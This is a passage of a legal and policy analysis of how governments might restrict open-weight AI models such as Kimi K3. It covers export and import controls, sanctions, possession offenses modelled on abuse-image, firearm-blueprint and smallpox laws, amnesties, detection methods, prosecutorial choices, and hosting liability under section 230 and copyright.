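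A chokepoint is a step that many users depend on and few organizations control. Before a model's weights are published, the developer is a chokepoint. A license requirement at that stage applies to one known company, which holds the only authorized copies and has a great deal to lose. Under a single-developer treaty, controlling publication would hardly require export law, because the members would run the developer and could write its release rules themselves.

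After a model's weights are published, the most promising targets for control are chips and large cloud companies rather than the weights themselves. Running Kimi K3 for thousands of agents takes many chips, and BIS already restricts exports of advanced chips. Large cloud companies are few and easy to find, but a rule about what they may host for domestic customers would be a domestic law, not an export control.

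Neither of these would stop someone with a portable drive and 16 chips of their own. Export law also doesn't cover a copy that one American gives another American inside the United States. The gap would be wider under a treaty among several countries, since members would presumably want technology to move freely between them. A file obtained in one member state could then spread to all the others without crossing a controlled border.

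### Banning imports of foreign models

American export controls restrict what leaves the country, so they do little about models that come from abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu (also operating as Z.ai) is on the Entity List. The listing restricts American exports to Zhipu, but Americans may still download its models.

In January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek published R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. The penalties would be those of the export control statute, so a person who willfully broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill would also ban AI exports to China and joint research with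 Chinese institutions. Congress has not passed it.

The ban has no compute threshold or capability test. A student who downloaded a tiny Chinese model for a class would be importing Chinese AI technology, just like a company that downloaded K3. The willfulness requirement would protect people who didn't know they were breaking the law, but after the publicity around such a ban, few programmers could plausibly claim ignorance.

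Whether a download counts as an import is less clear. In 2015, a federal appeals court decided in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* that the commission's power to stop infringing "articles" at the border did not extend to digital files sent over the internet. Hawley's bill refers to technology and intellectual property instead of articles, so a court could well read it to include downloads. Even then, the ban would cover only bringing a model into the country. Someone who downloaded R1 before the ban took effect could keep it, and a friend who later copied it from their drive in Chicago would not be importing it.

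The bill would also be hard to apply to models that developers outside China build on Chinese weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention models from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore that use Alibaba's Qwen as a base. Someone in the United States who downloads the Rio model gets a file produced by a Brazilian government, but most of the model's learned abilities probably come from China. A workable ban would need a rule for models derived from Chinese ones, and customs officers could not apply that rule by looking at the country of origin.

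#### Sanctions and informational materials

The president can act without a new law by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, the president can prohibit transactions with foreign companies and dealings in property they have an interest in. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table", according to Lawfare. More than 230 technology companies and organizations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

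The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. In 2020, two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, partly because people use the app to share videos and other material that the amendment protects.

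Weights are a harder case than videos. Nobody reads them, and a court might regard them as a tool made of numbers. But they are also published files that researchers study and share for free, and the exception is not limited to things people read for pleasure. Legion raised a similar argument about Fable in its complaint. A government that relied on this act to jail people for downloading a model would be taking a considerable risk. Congress could remove that risk by passing a separate statute, though the First Amendment would still apply.

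Treasury could more safely forbid business with the developer. This could stop American companies from paying Moonshot or signing the separate agreement that K3's license requires of large hosting businesses. But many users have no such dealings. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. The government might still argue that a developer keeps a property interest in a model it licenses for free, but that would bring back the dispute over informational materials.

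#### The Kaspersky ban

A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a separate power over the acquisition, import, installation and use of foreign adversaries' technology in American networks. In June 2024, the department used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, because it feared the Russian government could exploit the company's access to customers' computers.

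Kaspersky had to stop making new sales to Americans on July 20, 2024, and to stop sending them updates on September 29. The September deadline also applied to businesses that resold the software or built it into other products. People who already had the software could keep using it without legal penalty, but the Commerce Department strongly encouraged them to switch and warned that they would continue at their own risk. The executive order refers explicitly to use, so the department probably could have banned that too, but it evidently saw no need to threaten ordinary customers with penalties.

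This leniency is easy with antivirus software, which soon becomes nearly useless without updates to recognize new viruses, so most customers have a good reason to remove it. Weights don't depend on updates in the same way. A copy of K3 would write code as well a year after a ban as it did the day before, although its knowledge of recent events would be out of date. Ending sales would also accomplish little when most people download the model for free.

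The 2019 order rests on the same emergency powers as sanctions, so a ban on weights under it would also have to overcome the exception for informational materials. That exception was a much weaker objection in Kaspersky's case, because its antivirus was a commercial product with deep access to customers' computers.

### Chinese models already in American products

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove than radios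 on a tower, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

Their evidence came from three companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on American servers. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. It estimated that it could drop most of the models almost immediately, but that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognized the base model.

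The companies pay the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used, which explains why the committees found much of the use hard to track. The committees also acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Three large technology companies are too small a sample to establish how common such use is in the rest of the economy, but a sudden ban on possession would hit these well-known businesses, which have broken no law.

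The committees' worries about security are more relevant to a criminal law than their worries about market share. They report that an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Attackers also breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the fall, reportedly with the help of a DeepSeek model. An American import ban might reduce the number of attackers in the United States, but it would not stop those in other countries.

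The committees nevertheless did not propose making it a crime to have these models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight program, a standard for tracing where models come from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees also recommend an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains. Other recommendations cover sharing threat information and penalties for extracting capabilities from American models.

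Other proposals in Washington also mostly target government purchasing. Zhou describes two that were before Congress in October. The China FIREWALL Act would make federal agencies remove AI from "foreign entities of concern" and stop buying software that relies on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill would ban a list of Chinese developers' models from the Defense Department.

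| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What happens to a model they already have |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and, indirectly, their software suppliers | Agencies must remove it |
| Senate defense bill, Section 1651 | The Defense Department | The department must stop using it |
| House committees' recommendations | Federal contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | They may not use it for the restricted work |
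| Disclosure rule under consideration | American companies | They may keep it but must disclose its use |
| Hawley's bill | Anyone who imports Chinese AI | They may keep it if they imported it before the ban |

The administration seems to favor the mildest of these. In the summer, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, as Tech Policy Press recounts. By November, the administration was considering mandatory disclosure as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. President Trump had just returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping. As of early December 2026, an American company or hobbyist can still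 legally download and run a Chinese open model.

Section 1651 has the most ambitious definition of a restricted model. It would cover derivatives made by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a listed developer's model. Weight fingerprints could help the Defense Department enforce most of this, but they can't detect distillation into a separately trained model, so the department would have to rely on what its suppliers told it.

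## Making possession a crime

Export and import controls apply when a file moves, so a person who already has a forbidden model and does not transfer it does not violate them. A possession offense would apply to that person. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knowingly had the model without permission, but would not have to prove where the copy came from or what the accused did with it.

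### What the prosecutor would have to prove

Under American law, people possess what they physically hold, and also things kept elsewhere if they have the power and intent to control them. The owner of a locked storage unit possesses what is inside it, even from another city. For model weights, control should mean the practical ability to run, copy or delete the file. If the law also required a legal right to do so, a thief who ran a stolen model could escape a possession charge.

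The law must also specify what the accused must have known. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a man knew his rifle could fire automatically to convict him of having an unregistered machine gun. If a law defined forbidden models by training compute, the equivalent would be knowing that a model took more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which hardly any holder knows.

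A list of named models makes knowledge much easier to prove. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about imitation drugs, the Court accepted proof that the defendant knew the substance was illegal, even without knowing what it was, or knew what it was, even without knowing it was illegal. By the same reasoning, someone who downloaded Kimi K3 from a page with that name would have the necessary knowledge if K3 was on the list, even if they had never seen the list. So would someone who bought an unlabeled drive from a seller who told them it held a banned model. American courts also treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it.

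Lack of permission should be simple to prove if the regulator keeps a register of licenses. The accused could give a license number, and the prosecutor would check it. Without a register, the prosecutor would have to prove that nobody had given the accused permission.

The law also has to protect people who receive a file by accident. The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess an AI tool made to generate sexual abuse images of children, which is the closest any major country has come to banning possession of a model. The accused has a defense if someone sent them the tool unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. But the accused has to prove these points, whereas in *Staples* and *McFadden* the government had to prove knowledge. The American rule is much safer for weights, because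 a programmer may have dozens of model files with uninformative names and would find it hard to prove that they never suspected what one of them was.

### A laptop, a cloud account, an archive and a cache

Possession is easiest to prove when the copy is on a laptop or portable drive, because the device's owner controls it. The file's size is also some evidence that the owner knew it was there, since few people would overlook a 1.56-terabyte file. A 60-gigabyte model is easier to miss, especially on a computer that several people use. In that case, the prosecutor would need a download record, a chat log or signs that someone had run the model from the defendant's account.

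An engineer who stores a listed model in a rented cloud account possesses it because she can copy, run or delete the file, even though the disks belong to the cloud company and may be in another country. Colleagues who know the password can do the same, but access alone should not count as possession. The prosecutor should have to show that each of them knew about the model and meant to keep or use it. A person who only sends questions to a model on someone else's server does not possess it, because he has no copy to control. The British offense might cover such use because its definition of "thing" includes services, although it is hard to say what possessing a service would mean.

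A possession law could most easily make offenders of innocent people because of models left in company archives. DoorDash, which had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, could delete them all from its working systems and still have copies in old backups. Something similar has happened with smallpox virus, which is far more dangerous. In 2014, scientists clearing out a government storage room in Maryland found six vials of it that had apparently been there since the 1950s. Knowingly possessing the virus carried a minimum of 25 years in prison, but nobody had known about the vials, and nobody went to prison.

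An archive becomes a legal problem once somebody knows it contains an unauthorized model. Finding one model in years of backups can be expensive, and a company involved in a lawsuit may have a duty to preserve its records. A sensible law would let companies keep sealed backups until their normal deletion date, provided they didn't restore the model, and would let a court extend that date. Under the British act, if a company commits the offense, its directors and managers are also guilty only if they consented to it or connived at it, so an executive who knew nothing about the backup would not be personally liable.

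Caches are a harder case because software creates them automatically. When a programmer runs a script that names a model on Hugging Face, the site's standard software downloads the weights to a hidden folder, where they remain even if the programmer deletes the script. Courts have dealt with the same problem in cases about web browsers, which save copies of the images they display. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a man did not possess the thousands of illegal images in his browser's cache, since there was no evidence that he knew about the cache or could control its contents. In *R v Porter*, decided the same year, England's Court of Appeal held that a person does not possess deleted images if they can no longer retrieve them.

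These rulings would protect a beginner who didn't know the weights were still there, but probably not a professional who uses the cache every day. They also allowed some viewers of abuse images to avoid conviction by arguing that they had never possessed a copy. In 2008, Congress responded by making it a crime to knowingly access such images with intent to view them. A legislature could similarly make it a crime to use a forbidden model on a foreign server.

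### Four laws against having something

Many countries already punish people for possessing certain files or materials, and the laws differ widely in whom they exempt and how often authorities enforce them.

| Law | Knowledge | Main exemptions | Prison term | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on sexual abuse images of children | Prosecutor must prove it | Fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported | Up to 10 years, or 20 for images of young children | About a thousand federal sentences a year for possessing, receiving or sharing |
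| UK offense on AI tools that generate such images | Accused must disprove it | Unsolicited receipt, crime investigation, intelligence agencies, approved testers | Up to 5 years | None by late August 2026, when it was not yet in force |
| New South Wales law on digital firearm blueprints | Accused must disprove it | Licensed gunmakers, unsolicited receipt, some public-benefit work | Up to 14 years | Occasional charges, usually alongside guns or gun parts |
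| US law on smallpox virus | Prosecutor must prove it | Work authorized by the health secretary | 25 years to life | No known prosecutions |

The law on abuse images is the only one of the four with a long record of enforcement, and that enforcement depends heavily on technology companies. American online services must report the material when they find it, and in 2024 they and members of the public sent 20.5 million reports to the national clearinghouse. The companies find most of the material by comparing the hashes of uploads with those of known images. A similar system could find exact copies of a listed model on a file-sharing service, but not altered ones.

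The reasons for punishing possession of child abuse images mostly don't apply to model weights. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a child, and every copy harms that child again. Hardly anyone outside law enforcement has a legitimate reason to keep one. A frontier model can write malware, but most owners want it for legitimate work, such as writing payroll software. In the United States, the case for punishing possession is more contested when an image shows no real child. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, describes an October decision that protects possessing purely AI-generated images at home.

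The British offense on image generators avoids the problem of lawful uses because it defines the forbidden tool by its purpose. It covers a thing "made or adapted" for creating abuse images or making them easier to create. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the targets are people who optimize off-the-shelf models, for example by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. One anonymous web page linked to models that imitated 128 named victims. The government promises in the factsheet that the offense will not criminalize AI developers. Someone who has only the original, general-purpose model doesn't have a tool made for this purpose.

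A purpose test could work for some dangerous models. If someone post-trained K3 on instructions for growing pathogens, a law against models adapted for making biological weapons could cover the resulting model, but not K3 itself. A treaty that forbids outside models because they are too capable needs a different definition, without the purpose test that makes the British offense narrow.

Parliament also chose not to punish possession in every similar case. The same act has an offense on nudification tools, which claim to produce intimate images of people, and the title of that offense refers to making or supplying them. The act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026. A briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), notes that only certain provisions took effect on June 29. In late August, the official text still described the section on child abuse image generators as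 prospective, meaning it was not in force. The act is therefore a carefully drafted model for a law on weights, but there is no evidence yet about how well it works.

New South Wales's law on gun blueprints is probably the closest in form to a ban on possessing model weights. Since 2015, it has been an offense there to possess a digital blueprint for making a firearm on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any plan to make the gun. Possession includes control of a file on somebody else's computer, inside or outside the state, so the law covers files in cloud accounts. But a gun blueprint, unlike a model, has one main use, and a licensing system for gunmakers already existed, whereas no comparable system exists for the hobbyists and companies that use open models. Police also usually bring the charge after finding guns or gun parts, so past cases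 are little evidence of whether they could find people who have only the file.

The American law against possessing smallpox depends on the virus being scarce. When Congress passed it in 2004, two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, held the world's only acknowledged stocks. Congress could set a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison because almost nobody could have the virus innocently. The law also covers derivatives, meaning any variant that contains more than 85 percent of the virus's gene sequence. It doesn't ban the sequence, which scientists have published.

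A model that has just leaked from an authorized developer resembles smallpox in that only a few people have it and destroying their copies might still end the danger. None of those people has permission to hold it. Once a model has been on Hugging Face for a year, many people may have copies, and nearly all of them obtained theirs lawfully. A severe sentence that would be defensible for the first group would be absurd for the second.

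### The Center for AI Policy's permits

Lawmakers can start from a draft AI bill instead of the laws on images, guns and viruses. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) announced a full bill on advanced AI, which a Washington advocacy group drafted for Congress to adopt. The bill would require a license to possess a model's weights, though it did not propose a single international developer.

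The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. A new agency would sort AI systems into tiers. Systems trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP would initially be in the lowest tier, with no restrictions. A system would be of "high concern" if it had a capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it was at or very near the frontier. Anyone dealing with such a system would need separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment.

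Each permit would cover one set of weights, and a substantial change to the model would require a new application. The agency would consider how dangerous the weights are, the applicant's protection against theft, and whether only people with permits could get access. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would have 60 days to decide, and the applicant could appeal.

This could work for a dozen companies but not for the public. If 30,000 people a month applied to keep a popular high-concern model, and each panel could decide one application per working day, the agency would need about 1,500 panels, with 4,500 members, for that model alone. The bill has a two-page fast-track form, but its examples are narrow systems for tasks such as weather forecasting and fraud detection.

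The agency would probably refuse most applications for open-weight models. The bill requires it to weigh the benefits of open development and forbids automatic decisions. But the criteria for deployment include the ability to monitor a system and shut it down, which nobody can do once other people have copies of the weights. Zvi supports the bill's general approach and concludes that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal under any reasonable version of these criteria.

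The grandfather clause exempts existing systems, but its effect on model weights would depend on its exact wording. If the clause exempts any model published before the law, people can keep making new copies indefinitely. If it exempts only copies that people already had, each owner needs to prove when they got theirs, and anyone can change the date on a file. A law meant to reduce the number of copies would have to use the second version and let owners register their copies before a deadline, which would also give the government a list of those owners.

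The penalties depend mostly on whether someone defied the agency. Someone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or ignored an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in prison and a fine. The crimes that Zvi lists don't include merely storing weights, even though storing them requires a permit. He objects that a developer who never applies would face a lighter penalty than one who is refused a permit and goes ahead, which would reward developers for not applying.

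Under the bill, if the president declared an emergency over a national security risk from AI, the government could seize model weights, suspend permits and limit access to hardware for up to a year without approval from Congress. Emergency seizure would be the most clearly useful part of the bill after a leak because the government could act within hours, but it would have to know who had the copies. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole bill unconstitutional. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had seen in his career.

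The successor bill was narrower, at least in its public description. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced that the Responsible AI Act of 2025 would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run for V3, so the exemption would probably cover most developers of open-weight models. The announcement describes deployment permits granted after an independent audit, and it keeps the emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties. It doesn't mention permits for weights or a grandfather clause. It also omits criminal penalties, which the 2024 announcement had listed among the main provisions, and the Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) refers only to civil liability. Even so, the Center described the 2025 bill as ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing.

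### Amnesty, compensation and licenses

A law that bans something people already own usually gives them time to get rid of it. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns after it banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1996. Unlike someone who surrenders a gun, someone who hands over model weights may still have copies, so officials gain nothing by collecting the weights. An amnesty would therefore amount to a deadline for deleting them.

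The American ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, is a better guide to what would happen. In December 2018, the government gave owners 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in, without compensation. It estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000 of them, but a few weeks after the deadline the responsible agency had received fewer than a thousand. Other owners may have destroyed theirs at home, but nobody could tell how many had. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2024.

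The deadline should depend on how the holder uses the model. A company such as DoorDash may need months to replace a model built into a larger system, whereas a hobbyist can delete a folder in a minute. Both also need time to learn about the law. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), guidance on separate British offenses of possessing certain pornographic images, appeared on October 16. Those offenses took effect on November 6, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). Three weeks may be enough for an individual who follows the news, but it would be far too short for a company that has to find out which models its suppliers use.

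Paying people for each copy would be foolish, because anyone could download a free model just to claim the money. Owners would also keep their hardware, which can run other models. The serious losses would fall on businesses that had lawfully built products on a banned model and had to rebuild and test them. A government could pay part of that cost for companies that could show they were using the model before it announced the ban. United States law probably does not require compensation, since a federal appeals court rejected bump-stock owners' claims for it, but offering it would give companies a reason to declare the models they had.

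Researchers would need exemptions, because they study weights to learn how models work and how to remove dangerous abilities, and someone should probably study the forbidden models. Britain will let ministers approve organizations to possess image generators for testing. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

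Approving organizations one by one is reasonable for image generators, which few people need to test, but it would be too restrictive for general-purpose models, which thousands of academics use. A university could instead hold one license for all its staff, keep the most dangerous models on computers without an internet connection, and record who uses those models. Independent researchers would still have trouble qualifying, although some of the best work on open models comes from people without a university post.

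### Fines, prison and the scale of use

Most holders of an old public model would deserve a warning rather than a trial. The regulator could begin by ordering them to delete the model and not obtain it again. A holder who ignored the order could face a civil fine, and would commit a crime only by knowingly defying it a second time. The order would also settle whether the holder knew the file was illegal, because it would identify the exact file. A leaked model needs a faster procedure, and someone who knew that a copy was stolen would hardly need a warning.

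Britain uses similar alternatives for knives. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a power for police to seize and destroy bladed articles they find on private property, and a new offense of possessing one with intent to cause harm. Police can therefore take away a dangerous object without treating every owner as a criminal. Seizure is less effective for weights because the owner may have another copy, but combining it with an order not to replace the model would at least mean that any later possession was deliberate.

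A legislature could also limit the offense to large-scale use. The K3 user with 16 H200 chips could generate about 44 million tokens a month handling one request at a time, or about 380 million handling 54 at a time. A threshold of 100 million tokens a month would exempt one person asking questions but cover a small commercial service on the same hardware. It would also cover one person running dozens of agents, which is desirable if the concern is automated hacking or AI research.

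With such a threshold, police would have no reason to search ordinary laptops, and investigators could rely on cloud bills and chip registrations. But prosecutors would need usage records, which an owner can delete. The threshold would also not cover someone who wanted just one set of instructions for making a pathogen. An offense of possessing a model with intent to cause serious harm could cover that person, if there were evidence of the plan.

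### How police would find a private copy

Police would probably start with download records. Hugging Face or an internet provider may be able to connect a download to an account or an internet address. BitTorrent is easier to monitor because downloaders exchange pieces of a file directly and can see one another's addresses. Investigators already use these addresses to find people who share abuse images. Police could not use any of these methods to find someone who used a VPN, which hides the user's address, or copied the model from a friend's drive.

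Investigators could also look for signs of someone running a large model, such as high electricity use. Sixteen H200 chips at full power draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly nine times what an average American home uses. A home charger for an electric car can draw as much, so high use alone is weak evidence. Police once looked for indoor cannabis growers similarly, by measuring the heat from their lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that pointing a thermal camera at a home is a search and normally requires a warrant.

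Britain has a more direct way to find abuse images at the border, where the 2026 act lets customs officers require travelers to unlock devices that the officers reasonably suspect contain them. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files with a police database of millions of known images. A traveler who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offense, and officers can seize the device for a full examination. In trials where travelers could refuse, officers examined 44 devices. About 31 of them (70 percent) produced useful intelligence, and about ten of those results were relevant to protecting children. The sample is small, and the factsheet does not explain how officers chose the travelers, so we can't infer from the results what scanning the general public would find.

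The scan finds only known files, so it would miss a K3 that someone had compressed at home, much as it misses newly made abuse images. Computing a hash of all 1.56 terabytes would also take about 26 minutes from a portable drive that reads one gigabyte per second. Officers could check a small sample of the file instead, but they couldn't check an encrypted drive unless they could make the owner unlock it. Border searches would also miss copies sent over the internet.

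To find most private copies, a government would have to require scanning software on people's own computers. Apple announced in 2021 that it would check iPhone photos for known child sexual abuse images before users uploaded them to its cloud service. It abandoned the plan the next year, after security experts warned that governments could make the company search for other material. Scanning for weights would be more intrusive, since it would have to cover files that people never upload. Anyone hiding a copy could avoid the scan by using a computer without the software, so the people who lost privacy would mainly be those who had no copy.

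### Whom prosecutors would choose

If 30,000 people in a country illegally possessed a frontier model and the country could prosecute 300 a year, 99 percent of them would go uncharged in any given year. Prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge, and the easiest people to find would be those who had talked about having the model. A researcher who published a paper on its flaws would be much more visible than a criminal who used it to write malware.

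People could also come under suspicion because of their nationality, especially if most of the listed models were Chinese. In 2018, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that led to charges against a number of academics, many of Chinese descent. Several cases collapsed. The department ended the program in 2022 and acknowledged that it had contributed to a perception of bias. Defendants who believe prosecutors singled them out have little chance of proving it. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges racial bias must show, even to get access to the government's records, that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race but did not. Because possession is a secret offense, the defendant usually can't know who those people are.

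Governments could reduce the risk that prosecutors use the law to target critics or commercial rivals by requiring a senior prosecutor's approval for every case and publishing the criteria for bringing charges. Requiring police to send a deletion order first would help more, because the recipient could avoid prosecution by deleting the model.

### What punishing possession would gain

The best argument for the offense is that transfers are hard to prove. Suppose police find a leaked frontier model on an encrypted drive that belongs to a man with no connection to the developer. He may have bought it from the thief, downloaded it from a stranger or copied it for a friend. None of these explanations is innocent, but without a witness or a record, prosecutors might not be able to prove any of them beyond a reasonable doubt. A possession offense would let them convict him for having the model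 or, more usefully, offer him a lighter sentence for naming the person who supplied it. The offense would also give police grounds to act before he used the model to hurt anyone.

Supporters can also argue that punishing possession reduces demand. Governments make this argument about abuse images, whose buyers pay for further abuse, so fewer buyers should mean fewer victims. The reasoning applies to a thief who sells stolen weights, but much less to Moonshot, which gives its models away to millions of users around the world and would be unlikely to stop because one country punished downloads. A possession ban might still persuade programmers to stop writing software for a listed model, though a ban on business use would achieve much of that without threatening individuals.

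A ban on possession would be least likely to deter the most dangerous people. Banks and most hobbyists would comply immediately, but someone planning to kill thousands of people with a pathogen already risks life in prison and is unlikely to be deterred by five more years for possessing the model.

The threat of prison could slow the response to a leak. The first person to notice a stolen model on an obscure forum may have just downloaded it, and if they expect a criminal charge, they will probably delete the file and tell nobody. Yet an early report could matter more than any later prosecution, because the authorities have a realistic chance of removing every copy only while there are few. American law on child sexual abuse images protects people who promptly report what they find, but only if they had fewer than three images. A law on model weights would have to protect anyone who reported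 a leak within a day or two and kept no copy, even if they had downloaded the model on purpose.

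## Liability for hosting and sharing weights

Most people get models from websites, which a government can act against without searching anyone's home. A few companies store or run most of the open-weight models that people use. It is hard to decide how much one of these companies must know about a single file among millions before the law holds it liable.

### From the uploader to the cloud

Suppose a man buys a stolen model from the thief and uploads it under its real name to a download site. A mirror site automatically copies everything posted there. Someone makes a torrent from the mirror's copy, and a start-up loads the model onto rented servers and sells access to it.

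The uploader is the easiest to convict. The prosecutor would have to prove that the uploader knew which model the file contained and made it available to others, but not that anyone downloaded it.

The download site's software accepted the file without any employee looking at it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided the attackers merely by failing to keep terrorists off services that were open to everyone. A fair hosting offense would similarly require that the site knew about the particular file, for instance because someone had sent it the file's address. A site that advertised itself as a source of banned models would deserve less protection. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a company that distributes software to promote copyright infringement is liable when its users infringe.

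The people who run the mirror may know even less, since a program chose the file. But a mirror can keep a copy after the original site deletes its own, so notifying only the original site is not enough. The law could require a site that receives a notice to pass it on to any mirrors it knows of.

Anyone who downloads a model over BitTorrent also uploads pieces of it to other users, and so becomes a distributor even if they only wanted a copy. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld a man's conviction for distributing abuse images that he had left in a folder that other users of a file-sharing program could copy from. If distributing weights carried a much longer sentence than possessing them, prosecutors should have to prove that the accused knew the program was sharing the file. People who run sites that list torrents can also be liable, even if the sites store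 none of the files. In 2009, a Swedish court sentenced four men behind The Pirate Bay to a year in prison each for assisting copyright infringement, though an appeals court later shortened three of the sentences.

If the cloud company offers a menu of models that it runs itself, it chose each model and knows its name. If it rents out bare machines, it sees how many chips the start-up uses but normally not what is running on them. The start-up is in the same position as the uploader, because it picked the model.

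### American platform immunity

According to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Section 230*, a 1996 American law generally prevents courts from holding online services liable for information that someone else provided. Courts have used it to dismiss many kinds of lawsuits. It would probably cover a site that stores a model someone else trained and uploaded, unless the site helped develop the model.

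The immunity in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* would not stop a federal prosecution, because it has an exception for obscenity laws, child exploitation laws and "any other Federal criminal statute." Congress could therefore make knowingly hosting a listed model a crime without amending section 230.

An individual state would have much more trouble. In 2012, a federal judge blocked a Washington State law against knowingly publishing ads for sex with minors, after the classified-ad site Backpage argued that section 230 overrode it. Congress had to amend section 230 in 2018 to let states prosecute some sites over sex trafficking. A California law against hosting weights would probably face the same objection.

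Section 230 would also limit lawsuits by victims. If hackers used a model from a download site to break into a hospital, the hospital probably couldn't recover its losses from the site. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, published an argument that Congress should extend software liability to the distribution of models, although it is unclear how far platforms like Hugging Face should be responsible for checking the models they host.

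Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the White House discussed a similar measure, an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed new regulation blocked the order. An executive order can't override a statute, so a host that had only stored the model might still have been able to rely on section 230. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's 2026 framework for reviewing models before release expressly does not restrict open models after release.

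### Copyright notices

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property law, so copyright owners use the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026), the sender of a takedown notice must identify the work and the location of the copy, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and certify under penalty of perjury that they may act for the owner. The platform must remove the material promptly to keep its protection from liability. An uploader who objects can send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

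This procedure has removed copies of leaked models, including LLaMA, but it may have no legal basis when the file contains only weights. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights in most cases. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. Even if the developer's choices of data and methods counted as authorship, the weights might be purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect function. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up on its takedown requests as LLaMA spread and people began to contest them.

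No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Weights may also lack protection under European law. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* notes that a weight can only be expressed as a number, and that the EU's highest court denies protection to expression dictated by a technical function. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) raises the possibility that weights are a compressed copy of the training data or a work derived from it. In that case, the people who wrote the training data might have rights in the file, which would do little to help a developer get it removed.

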